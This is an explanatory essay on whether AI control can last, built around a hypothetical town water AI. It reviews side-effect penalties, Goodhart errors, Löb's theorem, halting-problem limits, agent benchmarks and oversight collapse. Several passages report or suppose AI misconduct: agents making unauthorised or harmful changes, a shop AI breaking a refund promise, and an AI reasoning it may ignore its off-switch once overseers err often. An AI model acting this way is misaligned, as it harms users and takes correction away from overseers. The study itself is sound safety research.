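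Forest fires are one case that researchers have modelled in detail. Mild fires are easier to put out, so the fires that still burn tend to be the extreme ones. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression bias. In their simulations of thousands of fires, which Kreider described in Discover Magazine, letting forests burn only in the worst conditions increased fire severity as much as over a century of fuel accumulation would. The simulated area burned each year also grew faster than fuel and climate change alone would explain.

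This is good evidence that suppression changes which fires a forest gets, but it doesn't show that suppression does more harm than good. According to the University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024), suppression still reduces the total area burned. Suppose mild fires would burn 900 hectares a year and kill 20 per cent of the trees, and extreme fires would burn 1,000 hectares and kill 80 per cent. Crews prevent 90 per cent of the mild burning and 10 per cent of the extreme burning. In the areas that burn, the share of trees killed rises from 52 to 75 per cent, but the number of trees killed falls by a quarter. Whether the forest ends up worse off depends on how much the mild fires would have helped it, for example by clearing away fuel.

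Natural Resources Canada's *Fire management* describes Canada's twentieth-century efforts to put out fires as "generally successful, though to the detriment of ecological values".

Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, found that Holling and Meffe and others had stated their generalisation too loosely for anyone to test it reliably. Cox also doubts that central control is the whole problem, because local communities can be just as prone to treating symptoms rather than the cause, and he cites research on groundwater users in Colorado and a fishing village in the Dominican Republic. Holling and Meffe support their theory with examples of failed control, which can't show how often control succeeds. They accept that society's control over nature has brought great benefits.

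### Outcomes that take care of themselves

An omitted outcome may have nothing to do with the target. The AI can hold the reservoir at 70 per cent without affecting what the town's children learn in history lessons. Over a month, most pairs of outcomes in a town are probably independent in this way. But almost everything competes for money, land and people's time, so outcomes are less likely to stay independent if the AI uses more and more of these resources to meet its targets.

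Independence also matters when the goal is measured with errors. Suppose an AI scores each plan by its true value plus an error, and picks only plans with extremely high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the plans it picks will be very good if the errors are independent of the true values and extreme errors are rare enough. It also gives a case in which the errors average zero but are large only for mediocre plans. Mediocre plans with large positive errors then get the highest scores, and the AI does no better than picking at random. The paper suggests that something similar may be happening when language models trained on an imperfect measure of quality get worse with more training.

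Some scoring errors do no harm because the AI has no incentive to exploit them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines a common AI training method that makes outputs more likely if they score above the current average. If the average is 5 and a harmful plan that deserves 0 gets 3, training will generally still steer the AI away from the plan, but the error becomes dangerous if the plan gets 6.

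An omitted outcome can also improve because the target depends on it. Cox's example is the US Endangered Species Act, under which officials often protect a single species in the hope of preserving its whole habitat. Conservationists have long argued about how well this works. An AI told to provide safe drinking water for fifty years has good reason to keep salt out of the aquifer, even if nobody mentions the aquifer.

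This protection disappears once the AI finds a substitute that takes fewer resources. If it builds a desalination plant, it no longer needs the aquifer. Cox quotes James Scott's account of German foresters who planted a single species of conifer and lost the hollow trees where woodpeckers and owls nested. The foresters put up nest boxes, and schoolchildren looked after artificially raised ant colonies. These efforts to replace the parts of the old forest that timber production turned out to need had mixed results, and anything people valued for other reasons had no such protection.

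### Penalising side effects

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is for the AI to avoid changing anything it wasn't asked to change. If the AI holds every attribute omitted from its goals constant, any improvement in its score is a real improvement for the person. Suppose homes get 1 unit of water, farms get 5 and the aquifer, which the goals omit, gets 3. With the aquifer held at 3, the AI can only even out the other two, which raises the true value from 2.71 to 3.30. But if the aquifer starts with 1 unit, the AI will preserve that shortage, and the true value can never rise above 2.77.

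Holding everything constant is rarely possible, so researchers have tried penalties instead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. Its designers can subtract points for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else in the house. The paper suggests a general penalty for changing the environment, but warns that an AI trained this way might also try to stop others from changing it. A NeurIPS reviewer made the same point with a growing tree, which the robot would have to cut repeatedly to keep it the same height.

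How much water the AI leaves in the aquifer depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Suppose the AI maximises ln a + ln b but loses λ points for each unit by which the aquifer's share falls below 3. It still takes all the water when λ is 0.2, leaves 1 unit when λ is 0.25, and leaves all 3 when λ is above a third. The designers would need to set λ roughly right for outcomes they hadn't thought of.

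Experiments have found the problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested a penalty for changing the world from its starting state, in a grid world where new patterns appear by themselves. The penalty almost always made the AI worse at its task. It also led the AI to destroy the new patterns, because that brought the world closer to its starting state.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had already found a way to avoid some of these incentives. They penalised the AI for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing at that step. Because the comparison was no longer with the world's original state, the AI wasn't penalised for letting the tree grow. This worked in small grid worlds designed to expose bad incentives, where simpler penalties failed.

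*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards an AI for staying able to do other tasks people might ask for later. The town's AI would have a reason to keep the aquifer fresh in case someone wanted a well. This is better than rewarding reversibility, which stops working once the task requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. But someone still has to choose the range of future tasks. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed penalties of this kind and found that they were promising against some side effects but that important problems remained unsolved.

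### Revising the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let the person change the robot's goal at regular intervals or switch it off. This isn't enough if the robot can waste resources, because it might ruin an attribute left out of its goal for a tiny gain in its score before the person could react. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond.

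The person can then name the attributes where an extra unit of resource would do the most good. If homes and farms have 1 unit of water each and the aquifer has 7, the council should name homes and farms. The council should stop the AI when all three reach 3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine their two remedies. In each round, the person names the most and least urgent attributes, and the AI trades one off against the other while holding everything else constant. If the AI can do this, the process leads to the best possible outcome.

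People can identify the most urgent attributes without knowing the whole true goal. For example, a resident can notice that the well water tastes salty without being able to list everything that matters in life, though they have to notice in time. A NeurIPS reviewer was therefore too strict in objecting that anyone who could identify these attributes would already know the true goal and could just give it to the robot.

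Suppose all three uses start with 3 units and the AI takes 1 unit a month from the aquifer. After a month, the true value has fallen only from 3.30 to 3.20, and a council that reviews the goal monthly can easily correct the problem. After three months, the aquifer gets nothing, so a council that meets quarterly would act too late. It might have heard no complaints before then, because homes and farms had been getting more water every month.

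Holling and Meffe describe how early success in controlling a target can also lead agencies to cut research and monitoring and concentrate on doing the same thing more efficiently. Canada did revise its goal, but slowly. Natural Resources Canada dates wider recognition of fire's ecological benefits to the 1970s, after decades of putting fires out.

### What current AI agents damage on the way

Researchers can now test whether AI agents harm things that nobody mentioned. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specified which changes the user had authorised, and a program checked every change the agent made. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer might also post an unauthorised comment on an internal ticket about the same problem.

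The agents met the user's goal in 89.2 per cent of 2,211 runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of the successful runs included an unauthorised change. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent.

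The rate was about twice as high when the target was linked to other records, such as a recurring meeting or a ticket in another system. This fits the idea that control does more damage where outcomes are connected, though the paper treats it as an association, not a proven cause. The test also measured whether actions were permitted, not whether they caused harm, and an extra comment on a ticket may do no damage.

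In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for actual damage to files and computer systems. They took 200 ordinary programming tasks and had one AI make small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions until another AI completed the task but also did some harm. They kept the 150 examples that AI judges rated best and gave them to four stronger models. In one task, the agent had to write a script that added the contents of one file to another and could run repeatedly without adding them twice. It did this by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked it to change.

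On average, the four models completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks, and in 58.2 per cent they completed the task but also did the harm being tested for. The second figure was 72.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 50.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest of the four. These rates are a poor guide to everyday work, because Chen and colleagues deliberately collected tasks on which weaker agents had already done harm. Some of the tasks may also be unfair, since people who checked 25 of them judged 4 invalid. If 16 per cent of all the tasks were invalid and all of those had been counted as harmful successes, the remaining harmful successes would still make up about 42 per cent of the total. Each test checked for only one kind of harm, so the agents may have done others.

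Both experiments show that completing a task is poor evidence that everything else is intact. They support Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem less strongly, because the agents caused damage through careless shortcuts and guesses within a single short task, not by draining a shared resource over years to improve their scores. Better judgement might prevent careless damage, but the robot in the theorem does more harm as it gets better at its job.

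### When a short list would be enough

To test whether a short list of protected variables is enough, researchers would have to measure variables that aren't on it. They could randomly assign some districts to an AI that manages them with a short list, and leave similar districts to their usual managers. Beforehand, people with no connection to the AI's designers would ask residents what they cared about and pick some of the answers at random to measure, without telling the AI which. The researchers would then set tighter targets and give the AI more equipment in some of its districts.

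If the list was enough, tighter control would not make the hidden outcomes worse. They would get worse if the town behaved as the theorem predicts, even while the listed outcomes improved. The trial should include a drought, because outcomes that depend on the same water may seem independent when water is plentiful. It should also last long enough to detect harm from an AI that does good at first.

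Suppose the researchers measured 60 hidden outcomes and found that none had worsened. They could be about 95 per cent confident that the AI was harming no more than 5 per cent of the outcomes on the residents' list. If the residents had named 400, the AI could still be harming 20 of them, possibly including the aquifer. Sampling can show that a short list is usually good enough, but it can easily miss a rare disaster, and it can't cover anything the residents didn't think to name.

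If the damage can't be undone, the researchers would also need to understand how it happens. They might show that salt can't reach the wells as long as the water table stays above a certain height. The council could then add that height to the list, which would protect the drinking water, the farms and anything else that depends on fresh groundwater, even if nobody had named it.

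## Whether control wears out over long periods

An AI that protects every outcome that matters this year has to do so again next year, after equipment has aged and software has changed. Ellen compares such lasting control to perpetual motion and expects it to fail eventually, while *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could keep its goals for millions of years. Which view is more plausible depends on how the risk of failure changes over time and whether an AI can hand its work to successors that are as safe as it is.

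### Small risks over many years

The hazard rate is the chance of failure in the next period, given no failure so far. If it stays at 0.1 per cent a year, failure is eventually certain, as it is with any risk that never falls. The chance of lasting n years is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for a century, 37 per cent for 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 years.

Now suppose the risk is 5 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that. The chance of lasting forever is:

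0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90

Most of the risk of failure comes early. An AI that does not fail in the first three centuries has about a 99 per cent chance of never failing.

If no single risk is 100 per cent, control has some chance of lasting forever when the risks add up to a finite total, and no chance when their sum grows without limit. In the second example, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10 per cent.

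Failure can still be certain eventually even if the risk keeps falling. If the risk is 5 per cent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and the AI is certain to fail at some point. But the sum grows so slowly that the AI would have a 69 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years. The certainty of eventual failure would matter little to a town that wanted protection for 300 years.

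In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", a government uses each secure period to secure another twice as long. This works only if the yearly risk of failure falls fast enough. If the yearly risk only halves from one period to the next, every period is as dangerous as the last. With a 1 per cent risk of failure in each period, the government would have an 84 per cent chance of lasting more than a million years, but it would still fail eventually.

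A group's hazard rate can also fall when none of its members is getting safer. Suppose half the towns in a country have an AI with a constant 1 per cent yearly risk of failure, and the other half have one with a constant risk of 0.01 per cent. The average risk starts at about 0.5 per cent. After a century, the average among the surviving AIs is below 0.3 per cent, because most of the riskier ones have failed.

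### Voting and repair

An AI can reduce its risk by running several copies of itself and following the majority. Suppose five copies vote on a decision, each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three copies are:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

That is about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times better than a single copy.

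Suppose a tenth of each copy's errors have a cause that all five share, such as a mistake in their training data. All five are then wrong together 0.1 per cent of the time. Voting can't correct these shared errors, so the majority's error rate is about a hundred times higher than before, and adding more copies can't bring it below 0.1 per cent. If the AI faced one such decision a year and a wrong answer was fatal, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would again be 37 per cent. To reduce the error rate further, the town would need copies that differ in their design, data and sensors, so that they make different mistakes.

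Voting also depends on repair. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently every year and nobody replaces it. After a century, any one copy has a 37 per cent chance of still working, but the chance that at least three of the five still work is only 26 per cent, so the five together are less likely to work than a single copy. If the town replaces broken copies every year, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that three or more never break down in the same year during the century.

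Repair can hold off wear for a very long time if each replacement is as good as the original. But after a few decades the town will probably want a better AI than the original, and someone will have to decide whether to trust it.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the town's AI acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, T. It plans to hand over to a faster AI that also acts only on safety proofs in T. The old AI can't check the new one's actions in advance, because the new one is supposed to find proofs that the old one would miss. Instead, the old AI has to prove in general that any action T proves safe really is safe.

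Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) why this fails. "Tiling" means that each agent approves a successor of the same kind, as each tile repeats a pattern. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets in the way:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Let P be "pumping the aquifer dry is safe". If the AI can prove in advance that T is right about P, it can go on to prove P itself:

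1. It writes a sentence, S, that means "if T proves S, then P". Sentences in arithmetic can refer to themselves like this.
2. It reasons that if T proves S, then T also proves "T proves S", and by combining the two, T proves P.
3. Since it trusts T about P, it concludes that if T proves S, then P is true.
4. That is exactly what S means, so it has proved S.
5. T has now proved S, so P follows.

The argument does not depend on any facts about water or salt, so it applies to other actions too. An AI that could prove that T is right about every statement could prove any action safe, which would make its proofs worthless.

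The old AI can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₅₀ can trust one that uses T₄₉, which can trust one that uses T₄₈. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the obstacle as a line of agents with successively weaker theories. If a new AI took over every two years, a line that started at T₅₀ would end after a century. But a designer who accepts T₅₀ has little reason to reject T₁₀₀₀, which would extend the line to 2,000 years. The obstacle is serious for a line that must never end, or for an AI that needs a successor with stronger axioms than its own, but it gives little reason to expect failure within a few centuries.

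#### Ways around it

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. The town's AI could keep improving its forecasts, but it could not change the part that checks proofs and opens the gates. The town would depend on that part being right for the whole period. The paper also proposes a more technical solution, in which agents reason about whether they can properly assert a statement rather than whether it is true.

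Another option is to change the logic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory and computer science become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. The paper offers two replacements that avoid this.

An AI could also give up on certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome.

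With probabilities, the risks add up again. If the AI is right to be 99.99 per cent sure of each successor and hands over every two years, the probability that all 150 handovers in 300 years go well is about 98.5 per cent. For control to last forever, each generation would have to be surer of its successor than the one before, by enough to keep the sum of the doubts finite. Haider uses Löb's theorem to argue that no method of containing AI can be foolproof. That is probably true, but 98.5 per cent over 300 years may be good enough for a town.

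### What the halting problem rules out

A council might want to check the AI's program once, before switching it on, to learn whether the AI will ever do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no checker can do this for every program.

The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. Suppose a harm checker could correctly decide whether any program would do harm. To find out whether a program stops, someone could write a new program that runs the first one in isolation and then poisons a reservoir. The new program does harm exactly when the first one stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Such a checker therefore can't exist.

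To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI can run any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can decide in every case whether to let such a machine act.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that people want to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. I would add that an AI used to plan a water supply, for example, doesn't need to run them. CSER warns that a program can still be too complicated to predict in practice.

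The busy beaver, an example Alfonseca and colleagues use, supports both sides. It is the simple computing machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. When their paper came out, the five-state case was still open because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but no one had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that the five-state busy beaver is a machine two researchers had found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. People solved this case even though the general problem is undecidable, but it took them decades to understand machines far simpler than any AI.

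The proof also depends on there being no time limit. If the council asks whether a program will do harm within a fixed number of steps, a checker can run the program for that many steps and see. This may be useless in practice, since simulating a century of decisions could take a century, and the checker would also need accurate predictions of how the world would respond. But these are problems of computing time and knowledge, which better computers and models could reduce.

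Alfonseca and colleagues don't claim that failure is certain. They accept that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though not zero. They also note that people use smartphones every day without a proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### Programs that always stop

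Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that nobody can check whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They recommend building AI from parts with proven properties and, in particular, designing it so that it always stops.

A basic neural network always stops, because it does a fixed number of calculations to produce its answer. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check each answer. With 20 bits, that is about a million checks. With 300 bits, there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could ever check them all.

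Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding method. A "judge" program checks each answer as the AI produces it and replaces any unacceptable answer with one known to be acceptable. In the town, the judge could replace any order to pump more than 100 litres a second with an order to leave the pumps alone. The AI's final answers would then always pass the judge's check, however the AI worked internally.

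This depends on having an acceptable replacement for every situation. Leaving the pumps alone is usually harmless, but an unstable system may need a strong push in the right direction. Past the edge of the safe set, no available action is certain to work. Someone also has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. They say that a program that always stops isn't necessarily aligned, and the same method could guarantee that an AI always behaved badly.

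Another problem arises when an AI agent runs in a loop, repeatedly acting, looking at the result and choosing its next action. Even if each pass ends, the loop may not. The judge has also approved only individual answers, and a hundred small increases in pumping could each be acceptable but together ruin the aquifer. Melo and colleagues would limit the agent's total number of steps, or subtract a penalty from its score that grows with time until stopping is always the better choice. They compare this to mortality in living things.

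A mortal AI is an odd choice for a job that lasts centuries. The town could replace it with a new one each year, but proving that each one will stop wouldn't show that a hundred of them in a row would keep the water fresh. A safe set is more useful here because its guarantee covers any number of steps, even if the program never stops, as long as the model behind it is right and the program doesn't change.

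### Certifying an AI that rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that Melo and colleagues leave the difficulty unsolved for an AI that rewrites itself. Someone can, in principle, check one fixed, finite system. But an AI that rewrites itself might become any of an unlimited number of finite systems, and a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can decide which safety properties hold across all of them. This is correct, but designers don't have to let their AI make every possible change to itself.

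The paper's main result concerns self-modification, in which a fixed rule turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and some further technical conditions hold, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the change will alter its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

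That conclusion doesn't follow, as an example in the paper shows. The example counts a program as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the rule deletes its answers to every input except 0. This makes every safe program unsafe. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore knows that the next one won't be, although the paper claims that no algorithm could decide this. The main result still holds, because it also covers programs not known to be safe or unsafe now.

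An AI can also keep changing and stay certified. The water AI could adopt a new pumping plan every year, without ever settling on one, while an unchanged judge held every version to the same cap on the total. The theorem assumes a rule that breaks at least one safe program, so it doesn't cover this design.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. To check a general AI, the supervisor would have to be general too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a good objection to a chain of AIs that only give opinions of each other. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small, fixed program can check proofs from a far more capable AI. The town would have to accept that its AI couldn't make any change it was unable to prove safe, including some good ones.

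The paper states that its results don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Like the other results from computability theory, they limit what anyone can guarantee in advance about every possible system, and they don't give a failure rate for any particular one.

### What tests of AI agents measure

Tests of current AI agents do provide failure rates, though over much shorter periods. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, by this estimate, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

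Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its chance of success halves with every additional T₅₀, its 50 per cent horizon. For a task of length t:

chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ T₅₀)

The 80 per cent horizon should then be log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon.

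In late 2025 METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09 to the 50 per cent horizon. The model therefore fits this agent badly, although METR was very unsure of the 50 per cent horizon and gave a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, the ratio would be about 0.25.

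The low ratio could mean that the hazard rate falls as the agent works, perhaps because the early steps are the easiest to get wrong. A curve with a falling hazard rate that fits both horizons would give Claude Opus 4.5 a 12 per cent chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, compared with 0.1 per cent under Ord's model. But the ratio could also be low because the tasks differ. If the agent can do some tasks of any length and can't do others at all, the hazard rate across all the tasks falls, as it did for the country with two kinds of AI. METR's horizons come from many separate tasks, so the ratio can't show that an agent becomes more reliable the longer it runs.

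#### Running a shop

Business tests come closer to measuring long-term control, because the agent's earlier decisions affect its later results. In Vending-Bench, introduced by Andon Labs in 2025, an AI runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than a human participant, but every model failed in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery schedule. These failures were not clearly linked to when the AI's working memory filled up.

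A later version lasts a simulated year and starts the AI with $500. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average. The AI had become much better at keeping a business running for a year, but its bank balance doesn't measure how it treated customers. It had promised one customer a refund and then decided not to pay.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office. Claude lost money in the first trial, in 2025, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models mostly made a profit, with help from better tools and other AI agents, but people could still talk them into bad deals.

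#### From hours to decades

An agent's failure rate on short tasks reveals little about whether it can keep control for years, which depends on how often its failures become irreversible. An agent that fails one half-hour task in five might still keep a reservoir within bounds for years if it notices its failures and tries again. But salt takes much longer than half an hour to reach an aquifer, so an agent might pass every half-hour test while slowly ruining the aquifer.

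Even long tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If an AI gets through 100 simulated years without a disaster, the council can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk is below about 3 per cent, if real years are like the simulated ones. To show that the risk is below 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 years without a disaster. A thousand towns could collect that many in three years, but this would show the risk was that low only if their failures were independent and the AI's fiftieth year was no more dangerous than its second. Towns that ran the same software would share its mistakes, and three years would be too short for slow damage to appear.

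### Sudden loss of oversight

So far, the hazard rate has risen or fallen from one period to the next. Li and Lu (2026), in their November preprint *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, describe how control might instead collapse suddenly and be hard to restore. By control they mean people's power to allow or forbid what an AI does, which they distinguish from steering a system towards a chosen state. In the town, this power is the council's control of the AI, not the AI's control of the water.

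Their model compares the variety of an AI's behaviour, A, with the variety its overseers can recognise, C, both in bits. C grows as overseers work at recognising more behaviour, and shrinks through staff turnover, changing standards and updates to the AI. If C falls below A, these losses speed up.

Suppose A is 10 bits, the council's work adds 1.5 bits a year, and overseers normally lose 10 per cent of C a year, but 20 per cent when C is below A. If C starts above 10 bits, it settles at 15, where a 10 per cent loss equals the 1.5 bits added each year. If it starts below 10 bits, it settles at 7.5, where a 20 per cent loss equals the same 1.5 bits. The same effort can therefore maintain either good or bad oversight, depending on the town's history.

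If the council cuts its work to 0.9 bits a year, C drifts down from 15 towards 9, and once it passes 10, the faster losses begin. Restoring the old budget of 1.5 won't bring it back, because the council would need more than 2 bits a year to raise C above 10 again, although just over 1 would have been enough to keep it there. Mathematicians call this dependence on history hysteresis, and a fold is the point at which the good resting level disappears. Good oversight in this model is therefore only locally stable.

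The collapse depends on how sharply the extra losses begin. In the example, they start the moment C falls below 10. If they came on gradually, over a width of about 3 bits in Li and Lu's equation, there would be only one resting level for any budget. Oversight would get worse when the council cut spending and recover when the council restored it. Nobody has measured how sharply the losses begin, or whether they exist. As evidence for them, Li and Lu cite a finding that training an AI on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely. That finding is about AI models, so it gives little reason to think that overseers lose their skills faster once they fall behind.

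They also assume that the same effort always adds the same amount of recognition, but acknowledge that oversight might keep up indefinitely if AI tools made overseers more productive as AI became more capable. This assumption matters a great deal because the case for lasting control relies on using AI to check AI. They calculate that the oversight needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks the AI can do, so doubling the tasks adds about one bit. But they note that measured audit costs grow faster than this, which would make wide-ranging AI harder to oversee than their formula suggests.

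Their best evidence is about how much people miss. In two randomised trials at medical journals, a single reviewer caught between 21 and 30 per cent of the errors. At those rates, a journal would need about 8 to 13 independent reviewers to miss no more than 5 per cent. Li and Lu counted an average of about 1.3 reviewers per change in four large open-source software projects. These figures suggest that oversight is often thin, but they don't show that it collapses. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss different errors, and adding reviewers won't help catch errors that they all overlook.

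Li and Lu say that nobody has verified any of their claims on a real system. A region could test the main claim by cutting the budget for inspecting its AI in a few randomly chosen towns for a year. It would then restore the budget and plant harmless errors to see how many the inspectors caught. If oversight had collapsed, some of those towns would keep missing more errors for years than other towns that spent the same amount.

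## Whether an agent can follow another's changing interests

An AI serving a town could keep its skills for a century, with overseers who kept up with it, and still fail the residents because their interests had changed. It has to infer what they want from what they say and do, but they adjust their behaviour once they notice it steering them, and the steering can also change what they want.

### Wishes and mistakes

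No sensor measures a person's wishes directly. Because people sometimes choose badly, an AI that infers wishes from behaviour also has to infer how good people are at getting what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both.

Take a farmer who can plant wheat or beans and plants wheat every year. At least three explanations fit:

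- The farmer prefers wheat and chooses well.
- The farmer prefers beans and always picks the wrong crop.
- The farmer has no preference and plants wheat out of habit.

All three explanations predict that the farmer will plant wheat next year, so watching forty more harvests wouldn't show which is right. Asking the farmer wouldn't settle it either, because an answer is also behaviour, and a farmer who wants beans but gets everything backwards would ask for wheat. Whatever preferences the AI attributes to a person, there is some way of choosing that would lead someone with those preferences to do exactly what the person does.

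The AI can't avoid the problem by choosing cautiously. If the right crop is worth 1 to the farmer and the wrong one −1, an AI that supplies the wrong seed loses 2 points compared with the best choice. Choosing the seed by coin toss loses 1 point on average, whichever crop the farmer prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

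Scientists normally choose the simplest of several rival explanations, but the paper's main result is that this doesn't work here. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program that scores wheat highly and picks the best crop needs only two minus signs to become one that scores beans highly and picks the worst. A program for the habit needs no preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that a realistic account of a person is longer because it has to describe their mistakes in detail. In one experiment the paper cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

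In practice, nobody believes that the farmer gets everything backwards. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let an AI work out the rest. For instance, the AI might assume that people choose better when they are rested and informed than when they are drunk or rushed.

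Knowing how a person reached a decision might also help. In the paper's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. An observer who could read her reasoning and knew what each step meant could tell which, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a human brain.

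Modest assumptions are probably enough to show that residents dislike salty water, but are less likely to show what they really want done with the canals. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. An AI can learn what people want, but somebody has to supply its assumptions, and different assumptions could produce a different answer from the same data.

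### Learning the goal while helping

Researchers have built this uncertainty into a model called an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines it as a game in which a person and an AI take turns acting in the same world to achieve the person's goal, which the AI doesn't know. The AI starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions. In the paper's example, the person and the AI build one of two Tetris shapes out of blocks, and only the person knows which.

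The town's AI might start with a 50 per cent chance that the residents care about the herons. The residents complain in 80 per cent of the years when nests fail if they care, and in 20 per cent if they don't. One complaint raises the AI's estimate to 80 per cent, and a second to 94 per cent.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that an AI that is unsure of the goal can have a reason to leave its off-switch alone, because a person's decision to use the switch is evidence about what they want. Suppose the AI thinks a new canal plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the residents and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 4 on average. If the council would stop the plan only when it was bad, letting the council decide is worth 7 on average.

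This reason weakens if the council makes mistakes. If the council decides wrongly in a share e of cases, letting it decide is worth 7 − 10e, so the AI does better to ignore it once e passes 30 per cent. Once the AI is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

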